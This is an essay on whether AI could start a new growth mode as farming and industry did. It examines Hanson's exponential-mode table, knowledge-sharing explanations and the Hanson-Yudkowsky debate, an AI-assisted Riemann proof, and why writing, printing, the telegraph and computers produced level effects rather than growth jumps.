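# Whether AI shares the mechanisms behind past accelerations of economic growth

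## Growth modes and the comparison with AI

For most of human history the world economy grew too slowly for anyone to notice. Today it grows by a few per cent a year. Growth sped up at least twice, once after people took up farming about ten thousand years ago and again with the industrial revolution of the last three centuries. Economists track it through gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, and often express its pace as a doubling time, the number of years the economy takes to double at its current growth rate. A growth mode is a long period in which the doubling time stays roughly steady, and a growth-mode transition is a shift to a much faster mode. Some writers expect artificial intelligence to bring the next transition. Their case is stronger if AI speeds up growth by the same means as farming and industry did than if only the growth curves look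 alike.

The early part of that graph is a reconstruction, because there are no national accounts from 5000 BC. A much-used series comes from the economic historian Brad DeLong. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, he combined recent output data, historical population figures and "crude estimates" of income per person.

### Hanson's table

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted combinations of exponential curves to DeLong's series. He first replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones based partly on genetic evidence, which left 54 data points over two million years. The numbers differ between versions of the paper. In the version of 3 May 2000, the growth modes in Hanson's preferred fit are as follows:

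| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings of world product it added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

Two entries look odd. Foraging has a speed-up although no human economy came before it, because Hanson compares it with the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. Industry becomes dominant only in 2020, with a doubling time far shorter than any the world economy has shown. In this fit, the industrial transition is slow and was still under way in 2000, when the actual doubling time was about 15 years. Hanson attributed the gap between the actual and fitted doubling times to the world being halfway through the transition. The gap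 has not closed since. The International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), a rate that would double the world economy in nearly 23 years.

Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponential curves. That fit gives doubling times of 230,000 years for foraging, 860 for farming and 15 for industry. It also gives a fourth mode, which starts in 1730 and has a doubling time of 58 years. He found this mode hard to interpret and labelled it with question marks. The two fits agree well about farming but poorly about industry.

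### From the table to a doubling time of weeks

Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that the factor by which each new mode outpaces the last always comes from the same distribution, so past factors can be treated as samples of the next one. Dividing 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. Even at the slowest of these rates, the economy would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

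He dates the transition in a similar way, from how much earlier modes grew before another replaced them. If industry had lasted through as many doublings of world product as foraging or farming, its successor would have arrived in 1996 or 1976, respectively. If it lasts through as many doublings as brain growth did, its successor will arrive in 2072. A different way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. He concludes that a new mode is likely within a century, if faster modes are possible at all.

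The estimate of "weeks" is uncertain, because the same procedure applied to the four-curve fit gives possible next doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Whether the estimate is two weeks or four years therefore depends partly on which of two curves is preferred, one with an average error of 1.7% and the other 1.8%. Hanson's own statements have varied accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), which announced the work on a mailing list in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years, while the abstract of another version of the paper gives a doubling time "measured in days, not years". In *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy who takes the prospect of explosive growth seriously, sees no very strong reason for the modes to follow any particular pattern, and calls the extrapolation a best guess at what happens if they do.

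### Why machine intelligence

The table does not identify a cause. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson proposed a candidate by elimination. He argued that a big improvement in one part of a large system usually improves the whole only a little, so no advance confined to a small sector could change the world's growth rate. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small share of a rich economy. Even radical nanotechnology, he thought, would mainly lower the cost of manufacturing capital, which made up less than a tenth of American output. By contrast, wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and every sector needs human time and attention, so a machine that could replace human labour would affect every sector at once.

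Hanson gave several reasons why growth would then speed up. A factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise a human one, which by itself "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". The cost of computing falls faster than the economy grows, so the cost of workers would start to fall just as fast. A faster-growing economy would also put more resources into computers, which would improve them even faster. He expected such machines to come from scanning human brains and running them as software. AI has since advanced through other methods, but his economic argument requires only that machines do most important mental tasks as well as people do.

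That argument and the table are separate pieces of evidence, and they do not give the same number. The only reason to which Hanson attaches a figure yields a doubling or quadrupling, whereas the table yields a factor of a hundred or more. In the May 2000 paper Hanson mentions formal models of an economy with machine labour in which the doubling time falls "to a year or so, or even much less". Reasoning about causes gets the economy to fast growth; the particular figure of two weeks comes from the pattern. (The magazine version has a slip as well. It predicts speed-ups of 60- to 250-fold from a 15-year doubling time, and a result of a week to a month. The division actually gives three weeks to three months.)

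### What "the same kind of event" can mean

Anyone who calls AI the same kind of event as farming and industry may mean that gross world product will again jump to a much shorter doubling time, that whatever made growth faster in the past will make it faster again, or that AI will need the same conditions before it can take effect. Hanson touches on conditions when he asks why the economy did not grow faster earlier if it was capable of doing so. The simplest answer he finds is that each growth mode is impossible until the economy reaches a threshold of size, density or technology.

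Growth modes can follow the same pattern without sharing a cause. Hanson's sequence begins with animal brains, which grew by natural selection, without any economy. In his blog post *The Great Cycle Rule*, he also notes that each mode has a characteristic cycle lasting a quarter to a third of its doubling time: ice ages for foragers, the rise and fall of empires for farmers, and the business cycle for industry. Ice ages and recessions have no known mechanism in common, and Hanson writes that he has "no idea why" the pattern holds. He still uses it to guess that the next mode will have a main cycle of about a week.

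AI could also share the mechanism behind past accelerations without causing a new one. It might add to knowledge as earlier inventions did without raising the growth rate, because some slower part of the economy limits overall growth.

Hanson argued about this in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished two ways of grouping things. We can predict that Socrates will die of hemlock because other people who drank it died, or because of what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle. The second prediction would hold even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock before. He thought that grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under a single word assumed most of the conclusion. In *The Weak Inside View*, he worried about extending patterns past a change in whatever produced them. Moore's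 law, the steady doubling in the power of computer chips, held while human engineers designed the chips, and its record offers little guidance about a world where much faster minds design them.

Hanson answered that every comparison leaves something out, and should be judged by whether it keeps what matters for the question being asked. He took his categories, including farming and industry, from the economics of growth, where researchers had tested them for decades, rather than picking impressive events. This is a fair defence of comparing the cases at all, but it does not explain why the speed-up factor should repeat, and the two-week forecast depends on that.

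A forecast can also be made without the historical pattern, and no step of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) depends on Hanson's table. The paper starts from research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year worldwide, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI share rivals the human share, total effort must grow much faster than before. According to the paper, this is enough to fit a century of technological progress into less than ten years.

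### Output, ideas and the Malthusian economy

To compare causes one needs a way of writing down what output depends on. Economists commonly write it as a product:

Y = A · K^a · L^b · N^c, with a + b + c = 1

Here Y is output, A is knowledge, K is capital such as tools and buildings, L is labour and N is land. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input. If b is 0.6, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling capital, labour and land together doubles output, just as adding a second farm with the same fields, ploughs and workers would double the harvest.

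A second farm needs its own fields, ploughs and workers, but it can use the same knowledge of crop rotation as the first. Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. In the formula, doubling knowledge along with every other input raises output fourfold. An economy that can build up all of its inputs, including knowledge, therefore gets back more than it puts in, and its growth can reinforce itself. Labour is the usual obstacle, because it can't be manufactured. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a report from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues that AI would remove this obstacle if it allowed capital to do the work of labour. More capital would then produce more output, which would pay for more capital, and most growth models altered in this way predict explosive growth.

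Before industrialization, the loop ran through population growth, and limited land weakened it. Ignoring capital, output per person in the formula is A · (L/N)^c, which falls as more people share the same land. If someone finds a better way to plant, income rises above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income per person is back where it started. An economy in which extra output turns into extra people is called Malthusian, after the English economist Thomas Malthus. If c is one half, doubling knowledge eventually quadruples the population and leaves each person as poor as before.

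The estimates fit this story. In *The Reality of Economic Growth*, DeLong estimates that world population rose from 5 million in 5000 BC to 425 million in 1500, an 85-fold increase, while yearly income per person rose only from $130 to $175. Total output, the product of the two, therefore doubled about every 950 years, close to Hanson's figure for farming, and almost all of that growth came from population. Between 1800 and 2000, by contrast, population grew about sevenfold and income per person more than thirtyfold. There is some reason to doubt the early income figures, though. For the series that Hanson used, DeLong calculated them from population growth, assuming that the two move together when people are poor. The slow growth in early incomes is therefore partly a result of that assumption.

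So "growth" in the farming row of the table means something different from "growth" in the industrial row. Hanson's forecast for AI is closer to farming because it describes a Malthusian economy, with computers in place of peasants. He expects owners to copy machine workers until the number of machines grows faster than the economy, which would drive the machines' wages down to the cost of running them.

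### Level effects and growth effects

A technology can make the economy larger once, which economists call a level effect, or make it grow faster from then on, which they call a growth effect. Only a growth effect can start a new growth mode.

In an economy that grows at 2% a year, a one-time gain of 20% would be enormous for a single invention, but it would only bring the economy to the size it would otherwise have reached about nine years later. Growth would then continue at 2%. If the growth rate instead rose permanently to 4%, hardly anyone would notice in the first year, but the doubling time would fall from about 35 years to about 18, and after 70 years the economy would be almost four times as large as it would otherwise have been.

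Level effects can also be negative. The Great Depression cut American income per person by nearly 20% in four years, according to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth*, but the economy was passing its old peak by 1939, and its long-run growth rate did not change.

Some forecasts about AI describe a one-time gain in output, and others describe a lasting rise in the growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out several possible paths for world output. On one, AI adds 7% over ten years and growth then returns to its historical 2.07%, which puts the world a little over three years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. On another, growth climbs from about 2% to 18% a year and stays there, so output doubles roughly every four years. That would count as a new growth mode, though a far slower one than Hanson's. Most people who study the matter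 expect much less in the near term. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group, including AI company employees, forecast American growth of 2.5% a year by 2030, compared with a usual medium-run forecast of 2.0%. Even that increase is a growth effect only if it lasts. Five years at 2.5% followed by a return to 2% would leave the economy about 2.5% larger than steady 2% growth would have.

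Even farming may not pass this test. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* reports that farming settlements held two to eight times as many people as foraging ones, and that sharp population collapses followed the early boom. According to *A model of long-term population growth*, the burst of growth that came with agriculture faded within a few centuries, and long periods of roughly exponential growth occurred on nearly every continent whether people farmed or not. This looks like a level effect, in which farming raised the number of people the land could feed and population grew to the new limit. A doubling time of 909 years could still be right as an average over many such booms and collapses. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data for the forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

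## New ways of accumulating and applying knowledge

Changes in how people handle knowledge may be a shared cause of past accelerations in growth. A better plough raises the harvest once, but a better way of spreading ploughs and other innovations speeds up all later improvement, so it could raise the growth rate itself. In *A History Of Foom*, Hanson proposes that past jumps in growth came mainly from "better ways to share innovations". If he is right, the rise of farming and the rise of industry had the same main cause, and AI may speed up growth in the same way.

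One can check the proposal by asking, for each growth mode, where people kept useful knowledge, how they passed it on, how they acquired more, and what a newcomer needed in order to use it.

### From imitation to journals

Foragers kept most of what they knew in memory and habit. A young hunter learned to make arrows by watching someone make them, and got no benefit until he had mastered the skill himself. New knowledge came from accidents and small variations that others happened to copy. Hanson thinks humans stood apart because they copied behaviour reliably enough for improvements to accumulate without genetic change. Chimpanzees also copy one another, but not well enough for that. He thinks language and large, friendly bands helped but may not have been essential.

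Farmers could keep part of their knowledge in living things. A strain of wheat with large grains that stay on the stalk results from many generations of selection, and a farmer who gets a bag of it benefits without repeating that work. Farmers also tested their crop at each harvest, because they had to choose which seed to save. In Hanson's account, trade routes then carried the best seeds and animals over long distances, and they proved useful in many different places. *The Growth Groove Game*, another of his blog posts, argues that better shoes help a little, while better seeds may let people settle a whole new territory.

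According to Hanson, the first burst of productivity in the industrial revolution came in agriculture and had little to do with machines. Farmers with an amateur interest in science ran small trials on their own land and reported the results, through journals and meetings, to farmers elsewhere who grew similar crops in similar conditions. A printed report could reach those farmers directly, while a new seed had to spread from district to district. Such networks suited machines even better than crops, because a machine depends less on local soil and weather, and its operator doesn't need to understand why a new model is better than the old one.

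### Journals that grew faster than the economy

Hanson's evidence for this last step comes from the number of scientific journals. In his model, a new growth mode starts as a small sector that grows at its own fast rate inside a slow economy, and the whole economy speeds up only when that sector comes to dominate it. Hanson therefore looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before the economy did. According to figures from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, the number of journals had doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world product still took around a century to double. By 2000 the world economy was also doubling about every 15 years.

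Hanson writes that this match supports his interpretation "only weakly", and his caution is justified. In Price's other series, important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so anyone looking for a match has several to choose from. Hanson also draws a different conclusion from each of his two fitted curves. If industry's true doubling time is 15 years, published papers are close to the basic unit of growth. If it is 6 years, the basic unit is some much broader measure of science-like activity, for which he gives no series.

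Growth in the number of journals also sped up. Between about 1650 and 1750, the number doubled only every 30 years or so. An observer in 1750 who expected the economy to start growing at that rate would have predicted growth half as fast as what eventually came.

More science has not brought faster growth lately. Researchers now publish about 3.5 million papers a year in the main science, engineering and medical journals. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) note in *The Scientization of Science* that Price wrongly expected a shortage of resources to end the rapid expansion of science. Yet the world economy takes longer to double than it did in 2000.

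Hanson again uses a threshold of size or density to explain why networks of specialists didn't appear earlier, in ancient Egypt for example. He argues in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* that scientific thinking appeared in many times and places but wasn't much use by itself, and that networks of specialists had to wait for an economy big and dense enough to support them. A journal of land drainage, for instance, needs enough readers with land to drain. He explains farming in a similar way, arguing that people eventually knew enough about plants and animals to live off one place. In another version of the idea, luck plays a part. A larger economy makes more attempts to find a new mode of growth, so one tends to appear at roughly a certain size.

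Nobody can measure such a threshold except by noticing that a transition has happened. A threshold also makes the spread of farming hard to explain. People took up farming separately in southwestern Asia, China, Mexico and elsewhere within a few thousand years, a short time compared with the whole foraging era. These societies did not share one stock of know-how, so it would be odd for them all to reach the threshold so close together. The warmer and steadier climate after the last ice age may be a simpler explanation.

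### Knowing why and knowing how

Faster sharing does not explain why people kept finding new things to share. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017) answers this by distinguishing knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Before the industrial revolution, people made iron without metallurgy and farmed without soil science, improving their methods through luck, intuition and long practice. Mokyr argues that such progress eventually stops. An ironmaker who doesn't know what happens inside the furnace has little idea which changes are worth trying.

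The steam engine is his best-known example of the two kinds of knowledge advancing each other. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 worked by letting the atmosphere push a piston into a vacuum. It depended on seventeenth-century discoveries about air pressure and on a working model built by the physicist Denis Papin in the 1690s. But nobody properly understood the physics of such engines until the mid-nineteenth century, and the engines contributed to that understanding. Sadi Carnot, whose 1824 essay founded the science of heat and work, said that watching a steam engine had inspired him. Builders of giant engines in Manchester and Glasgow then took an interest in his theory.

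Flight followed the same course more quickly. The Wright brothers flew in 1903 with no adequate theory of wings. Their success drew physicists to the problem, and fifteen years later Ludwig Prandtl published a way to calculate lift and drag, which led to better wings. Practical skill also gave scientists their instruments, from the telescope and the microscope to the X-ray methods that revealed the structure of DNA.

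Mokyr's explanation fits some industries better than others. It fits the water wheel, which millwrights had improved only slowly for almost two thousand years before experiments and mathematics sped up progress in the eighteenth century. But textiles made remarkable progress with hardly any science. Mokyr quotes the historian D. S. L. Cardwell, who found nothing in the new textile machines that "would have puzzled Archimedes". Several of the most famous inventors of the period had little or no formal training. Knowing why techniques worked therefore can't have started the industrial revolution in every trade. It better explains why progress continued when earlier bursts of invention had stopped.

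Mokyr thinks growth based on knowledge is harder to reverse than growth based on trade, because a society can lose its trade routes but can hardly unlearn what many of its people know. He has some evidence for this in that wars and greedy rulers repeatedly undid the growth earlier societies had gained from trade, while the political disasters after 1914 did little to set back long-run world growth.

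Hanson and Mokyr disagree about what science contributed. Hanson sees it mainly as a respected example of how experts could talk to one another, while Mokyr thinks its content mattered as well. Their accounts are still complementary. Mokyr describes a rough division of labour in which British craftsmen found things that worked and French and German scientists worked out why, and that arrangement is useful only if each group learns what the other has found.

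### The same questions about AI

A trained AI model holds a skill in a form that people can use without learning the skill themselves. In this way it is more like a farmer's seed than a scientist's paper, though it is far easier to copy than a seed. Jason Crawford points out in *AI can dramatically expand human agency* that a team of AI workers would all be copies of a single trained model. He says that a mistake developers correct once stays corrected in every copy, and that an employer can add a thousand workers in the morning and dismiss them at night.

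Ideas have always been nonrival, meaning that many people can use the same one at once, but skill has been tied to the people who learn it. Each surgeon has to train for years and can operate on only one patient at a time. Once a machine has a skill, it can be copied without years of training, and the number of copies at work depends on how many computers can run them. Journals spread the findings of experts, but readers still had to become experts themselves.

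AI can also put old knowledge into a more usable form. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Anthropic's AI, Claude, took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into code that a computer can check. People had expected that job to take years.

Some new knowledge comes simply from trying many things. Crawford mentions Thomas Edison's laboratory, which tested thousands of materials for the light bulb's filament, and the chemists under Carl Bosch, who tried tens of thousands of substances to find a catalyst for making fertilizer. Many copies of an AI could run such searches in parallel where simulations can replace laboratory tests. This would produce practical knowledge faster even if the AI didn't understand why the successful material worked.

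Applying knowledge may take longer than accumulating it. Farming spread at about one kilometre a year, by an estimate Crawford cites, and horses still did most of the ploughing two centuries after the first steam engines. Crawford expects AI to take decades to transform most of the economy, because people must adapt it to each new job. A company can copy a model in an afternoon but take years to reorganise its work around it.

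### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest example so far of AI producing knowledge dates from November 2026 and concerns the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The hypothesis matters because, if it holds, the count of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its predicted value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

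On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had confirmed every step.

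Alpöge described the division of work in a short note, quoted at length in Fernando Borretti's *Re* (2026). He had planned since his student days to attack the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help. He set out to combine two very different ideas that appeared together in a simplified "toy" version of the problem, then steered the work to a setting that resembled the toy version. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". So Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack, and Claude did much of the rest, including parts that left him "in awe".

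People disagree about how much the human contribution mattered. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses the months of expert guidance and thinks current AI could not have found the proof alone. A mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, isn't sure how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, and guesses "surely some of both". Even if Marcus is right, one expert working with an AI solved a problem that the world's network of specialists had failed to solve in 167 years.

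In Mokyr's terms, the proof has an odd status because it is certain and immediately useful, but Alpöge released it without a paper explaining the argument. Mathematicians can use it at once because many earlier results assumed the hypothesis. Three days after the release, Persiflage, who tells students that understanding is the goal of mathematics, was still looking forward to understanding the proof. Similarly, Newcomen's engine pumped water in 1712, when nobody could say exactly how heat became work.

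In Mokyr's account, further progress depended on somebody working out why the engine ran. An AI model may be able to do that kind of work instead of a person. If a model can build its next discovery on a proof that no human has understood, knowledge of why things work and knowledge of how to make them work can keep advancing each other at machine speed. If people have to understand the proof first, progress can go only as fast as they do. One proof isn't enough to tell which will happen.

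Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field, because a computer can check an answer without waiting for real-world results. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. But a crop trial takes a season and a drug trial takes years. The knowledge that raised output in the past was mostly about things like crops and engines, and the Riemann proof is only indirect evidence that AI can produce more of it.

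### Could anyone have picked out the transitions in advance?

In *The Growth Groove Game*, Hanson lists two dozen features that people have credited with humanity's rise, from fire and marriage to patents, and admits that "we just don't know" which ones mattered. His one rule for guessing is that the dates must fit. Anyone who credits writing with the industrial revolution has to explain why it did so little for growth before 1800 and so much afterwards. The rule is sensible but weak, because someone can always defend a feature that came too early by supposing that it needed a certain scale before it took effect. Hanson's own explanation of industry relies on such a threshold.

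The idea is broad enough that he has explained farming in three different ways. In *A History Of Foom* he treats long-range trade routes as the key. In *The Growth Groove Game* he is unsure that trade mattered much, since foragers had long traded over distances too, and he credits the seeds and animals themselves. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* he credits a slow build-up of know-how that finally passed a threshold.

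In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of their exchanges, Yudkowsky draws a different list from the same history. He singles out writing and science as innovations in thinking that shaped its course, and objects that farming "sets too low a standard" to belong with the emergence of the human brain. Hanson replies that few early farmers could write, and that what they wrote didn't help farming much.

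Trade in seeds, accumulated know-how, writing and science are all new ways of handling knowledge, so the general idea holds whichever of these explanations turns out to be right. It would also have led to false predictions, because writing, printing, the telegraph and computers fit the description and none brought a jump in growth on the scale of farming or industry. A deeper reason the idea is so loose is that "knowledge" in the growth formula covers whatever part of output is not explained by capital, labour and land, so explaining faster growth by faster growth of knowledge is nearly circular.

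A testable claim would have to be narrower, such as that useful discoveries began to reach new users much faster before growth sped up. For farming, archaeologists could compare the spread of crops with the spread of forager inventions such as the bow. If bows spread as fast as wheat, that would be evidence against Hanson's explanation. For industry, historians could check whether British harvests improved first in districts whose farmers belonged to agricultural societies. If harvests improved just as early in districts without them, the networks were probably not the cause.

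One can repeat Hanson's exercise with the journals for AI by looking for something that already grows much faster than the economy, and computing is the obvious choice. Hanson noted in 2000 that computer hardware had doubled every year or two for decades, and Crawford cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months in late 2024. If the economy ended up growing as fast as computing, as it did with the journals, its next doubling time would be about a year. That would be an enormous change, but the doubling time would be much longer than the two weeks Hanson gets from his table.

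However, computing has grown faster than the economy for more than half a century, and world growth has not sped up. Believers in the pattern can reply that journals grew faster than the economy for well over a century before the economy caught up. They could give that reply indefinitely, so they need to say in advance what would count as failure. A reasonable test might be whether world growth stays near 3% for another twenty years even though AI does most of the world's research and its results quickly reach farms, factories and hospitals. If so, a faster way of producing and sharing knowledge would not have been enough to start a new growth mode.

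## Writing, printing, the telegraph and computers

Writing let people keep records outside their own memory. Printing made copies cheap, the telegraph carried news across an ocean in a day, and computers took over calculation. None of them promptly started a new growth mode, as each should have if better ways of handling knowledge were enough. This is the best evidence that the knowledge account is incomplete.

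### Writing in Mesopotamia

Writing appeared around 3300 BC in Uruk, the largest Mesopotamian city of its time. Before that, people there kept accounts with clay tokens that stood for quantities of goods. They later sealed the tokens inside clay balls, then pressed them into flat tablets. Most of the several thousand earliest texts are administrative records. Writing made it easier to keep track of more grain, animals and labour than any official could remember.

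*Writing and the State* (Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan, 2024) studies the effects of writing using data on 32 early polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran, at 50-year intervals between 3450 and 2900 BC. Those with writing built more and larger government buildings and were more likely to have several layers of officials, but writing had no detectable effect on their military strength. Benati and his co-authors acknowledge that the comparison can't settle cause and effect, because local elites chose whether to adopt writing, and a government that already ran well may have had more use for it. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) provides some support for that concern. It placed 868 cultures on a family tree of languages to work out which traits came first, and found that writing more often emerged in societies that already raised taxes, though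 some of its samples are small.

No output figures exist for Uruk, and larger government buildings don't necessarily mean faster growth. Hanson's fitted curve has a single doubling time of 909 years for the whole farming era, with no change when writing was invented. The data are too sparse to rule out a modest change, but a hundredfold increase in growth would probably be visible.

Very few people could use writing at first. Scribes trained for years, probably at the palace's expense, and most readers were the ruler's officials. Merchants began to use writing only after 2000 BC, more than a thousand years after its invention. Some large states, including the Inka empire, never had writing.

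### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450, and within fifty years the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Most buyers were townspeople who had to read and calculate for a living, such as merchants, lawyers, officials, doctors and better-off craftsmen. Printers sold them hundreds of practical handbooks. The first known printed mathematics text, from Treviso in 1478, taught arithmetic to young men going into trade, and later books explained interest, exchange rates and double-entry bookkeeping.

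Economists have looked for an effect of printing in estimates of national income and productivity and found none, so Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, compared cities instead. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 European cities. He compared the growth of these cities with that of similar ones without a press, allowing for factors such as size, ports, universities and political status. The cities with presses had grown no faster in the century before 1500, but his headline estimate is that they grew 60% faster in the century after. In his basic regression, an early press made a city about a fifth larger by 1600 than it would otherwise have been.

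Printers might have chosen cities that were already likely to grow, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of printing. At first only a few men in Mainz knew how to print with movable type, and presses spread outwards from there, so nearby cities tended to get them sooner, whatever their prospects. Distance from Mainz had no connection with city growth before printing. The estimates based on distance are also large, which makes it harder to argue that printers were only following growth that would have happened anyway.

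The gains from early presses were concentrated in ports, where merchants could profit most from better bookkeeping. Away from the coast, an early press was associated with only a modest advantage, which could be due to chance.

All of this concerns where growth happened in Europe, and growth in one city may not have added to the world's. More people died in the cities of the time than were born there, so cities grew by attracting people from elsewhere. The benefits of printing also stayed close to the press. Transport and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Dittmar thinks printing did less for industrial techniques than for commerce, because those techniques spread mainly when skilled workers moved. Even printers kept their own techniques secret, and the earliest known printed instructions for casting type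 date only from 1540.

### The price of cotton in Liverpool

Before 28 July 1866, news took about ten days to cross the Atlantic by steamship. The telegraph cable cut the delay to little more than a day. Cotton merchants were among the first to benefit, because the exchanges in New York and Liverpool had newsrooms where they could read the latest prices for free.

Before the transatlantic telegraph cable, a merchant who bought cotton in New York had to guess what British mills would pay when it arrived. Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, collected daily prices, shipments and news reports from newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic for 604 working days in the year before the cable and the year after. After the cable was connected, the average gap between Liverpool and New York prices fell by 35%, and its variance fell by 93%. Average daily exports from New York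 to Liverpool rose from 460 bales to 632. The cable let merchants send more cotton when the mills were short of it.

The study makes an unusually convincing case for causation. The cable was the fifth attempt in almost ten years, and hardly anyone could have planned for the day it started working. Steinwender could also check her result against smaller disruptions. Before the cable, prices drifted further apart when bad weather delayed the mail ships, and afterwards they did so when the cable broke down. The American Civil War had ended only three months before her data begin, and the cotton crop was still about half its pre-war size. But the crop was similar in both years, and the result holds when she controls for daily supply.

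Steinwender puts the benefit of the transatlantic telegraph at 8% of the value of American cotton exports. That is a lot for one trade but small relative to a whole economy. If exports made up a tenth of American output and every export gained as much as cotton did, output would rise by 0.8%, or about five months of growth at 2% a year. Her figure leaves out slower effects, such as fuller ships, trading in cotton futures and the spread of production methods between countries. The last of these could matter for growth, but nobody has shown that any of these effects changed the long-run growth rate.

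### The computer puzzle

Computers fell in price far more than books or messages ever had. An ordinary desktop now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, according to an article by the economist Charles Jones quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2026). In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics", and economists have argued about the puzzle ever since.

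The first explanation that *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews is that computers weren't really everywhere. About one in four American workers used a computer in mid-1987, according to The New York Review of Books, and computers were still a small part of the country's capital stock.

Computers did eventually speed up productivity growth. Slides by the economist Daniel Sichel show American output per hour growing by 1.6% a year from 1974 to 1995, by 3.2% from 1995 to 2004, and by 1.7% after that. By 2004 output per hour was about 15% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) finds that making and using information technology added 0.64 of a percentage point a year between 2004 and 2012. This was slightly less than before 1995, but still more than a third of all productivity growth.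 Computers were still contributing to growth, but no longer speeding it up. Even during the boom, productivity growth was only about a percentage point above its average since 1889.

### Why growth did not jump

The measurements fit level effects best. If printing had permanently raised the growth rate of the cities that adopted it, their lead should have widened by a similar amount every century. Dittmar estimates that their lead over similar cities was about 21% in 1600, 30% in 1700 and 35% in 1800. Most of it appeared in the first hundred years, and in a related test the later gains were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. War explains some of the slowdown, especially in Germany, and printing contributed to the fighting by spreading the religious quarrels behind it.

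A one-time fall in cost should produce a one-time gain. Printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800, and book prices fell much more slowly in that period than in printing's first fifty years. The telegraph's gains were even more firmly limited, because once a merchant knew yesterday's price in Liverpool, a faster cable could save him at most one more day.

This explanation fits computers less well, because they kept getting cheaper for decades. For computers, it must also include the fact that cheap computing did little for the weak links, the necessary tasks it could not speed up.

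The number of people who could use each technology also mattered. Scribes were rare in Uruk, and most Europeans in 1500 could not have read a merchant's handbook. But a shortage of users better explains why faster growth was delayed than why it never came, since growth should pick up as a technology spreads. Growth did pick up for nine years with computers, then slowed again while computers, the internet and smartphones kept spreading. Computers also never became a large part of the economy. Jones (2025) showed in the talk *AI and Economic Growth* that the share of American income paid to computers fell from about 3% to 2% over 25 years, because their prices fell faster than their numbers rose.

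Adapting to a new technology can also cause delays. Chad Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, points out that firms have to retrain staff and redesign their operations before they benefit from a technology like electricity or computing. National accounts record the cost of this work but mostly don't count the result as investment, so they understate productivity at first and overstate it later. He and two colleagues found that the understatement can last well over a decade. This helps explain Solow's puzzle, but it can't explain a delay of centuries.

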